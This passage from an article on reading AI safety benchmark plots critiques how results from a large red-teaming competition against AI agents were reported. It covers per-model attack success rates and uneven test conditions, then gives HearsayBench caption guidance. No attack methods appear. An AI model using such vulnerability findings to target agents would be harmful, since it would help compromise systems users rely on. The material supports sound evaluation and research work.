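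The small number of scenarios also limits the estimates. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If an attacker can keep trying, the share of scenarios with no successful attack is arguably the better safety score. On that measure Opus 4.5 scores 65 instead of 99.5, with a standard error of about 8 points if the scenarios are a random sample. It is still the best of the 13 models.

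Conditions also differed between models. The organisers tested three of them, including Kimi K2, on only 29 scenarios because those models can't process images. This left out the computer-use tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with a success rate of 16.2%. The organisers added GPT-5.1 halfway through. They turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Haiku 4.5.

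This last difference affects the most quoted pattern in the results, which is that success rates within the Claude family fall as capability rises, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Haiku ran with reasoning on, while the other two did not. Three models would also line up in this order by chance one time in six. Dziemian and colleagues say only that capability might correlate with robustness within families, and conclude that the developer's training seems to matter more than raw capability.

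The lead author's blog post on the competition, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), has a heading saying that smarter does not mean safer, although it also describes the Claude pattern. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says more cautiously that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not correlate uniformly with capability.

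### What a published plot should state

A reader can't judge a frontier without knowing how the analyst made it. The caption or the text beside it should cover the following:

- **Models and dates.** Name every model with its version and reasoning setting, give the date of testing, and list any models left out. An earlier version of HearsayBench covered 11 models, and Iranmanesh and colleagues reported a 37% drop from understanding a situation to giving usable advice. With 15 models, the figure is 24%.
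- **Axes.** State what each score measures and which direction is better, particularly when a label such as "Capability" has a special meaning.
- **Error bars.** Say whether they cover the choice of test items, repeated runs, the judge or the participants. If they cover only one of these, name the others.
- **Estimator and assumptions.** "Free disposal hull" should come with a plain statement that it assumes a less capable model could be equally safe, and "convex hull" with a statement about mixing models.
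- **Range.** Give the capability levels at which the curve starts and stops, and mention any wide gap between them.
- **Leave-one-out result.** Name the model whose removal changes the curve most, and give the new values.

A caption for HearsayBench could read:

> The figure plots safety of advice (mean of physical and social scores, 1–5, higher is safer) against feasibility of advice (1–5) for 15 models on 400 English-language scenarios (October 2026). One AI model judged all answers. The line is the free disposal hull, which assumes that a model giving less feasible advice could be equally safe. It runs from a feasibility of 1.51 to 4.17, with no models between 3.63 and 4.17. GPT-6.1-Sol alone determines its height, a safety score of 3.08. The standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 0.05, excluding judge error, so GPT-6.1-Sol's 0.02 lead over Kimi-K2.6 is not meaningful.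 Without GPT-6.1-Sol, the line would be at a safety score of 3.06 up to a feasibility of 3.11, then at 2.91 up to 3.63. Removing any other model has no effect.

This is long for a caption, but it takes less space than the plot, and most of it needs no calculation beyond redrawing the line 15 times.

### Signs that a plot claims too much

Readers can spot many problems without the underlying data, and counting the undominated models is a good first step. If there is only one, the frontier has no slope, so the plot can't support any claim about how much capability is given up for safety. If there are two, the slope compares two products, possibly from companies with very different safety training.

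Very small error bars are suspect when a test has many attempts but few scenarios or participants. The competition paper's 95% interval for agents that use tools runs from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow was probably calculated as if every attempt were independent.

A correlation alone is not enough to claim that a trade-off does or does not exist. In HearsayBench, most of the correlation comes from the seven models whose advice is least feasible, and none of them is on the frontier.

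Readers should also check whether another reasonable safety score would change the conclusion. GPT-6.1-Sol ranks first for safety on physical harm and seventh on social harm, but a plot of the average shows neither rank. If a paper tests several kinds of safety but plots only a combined score, readers should look for the separate results before accepting the curve.
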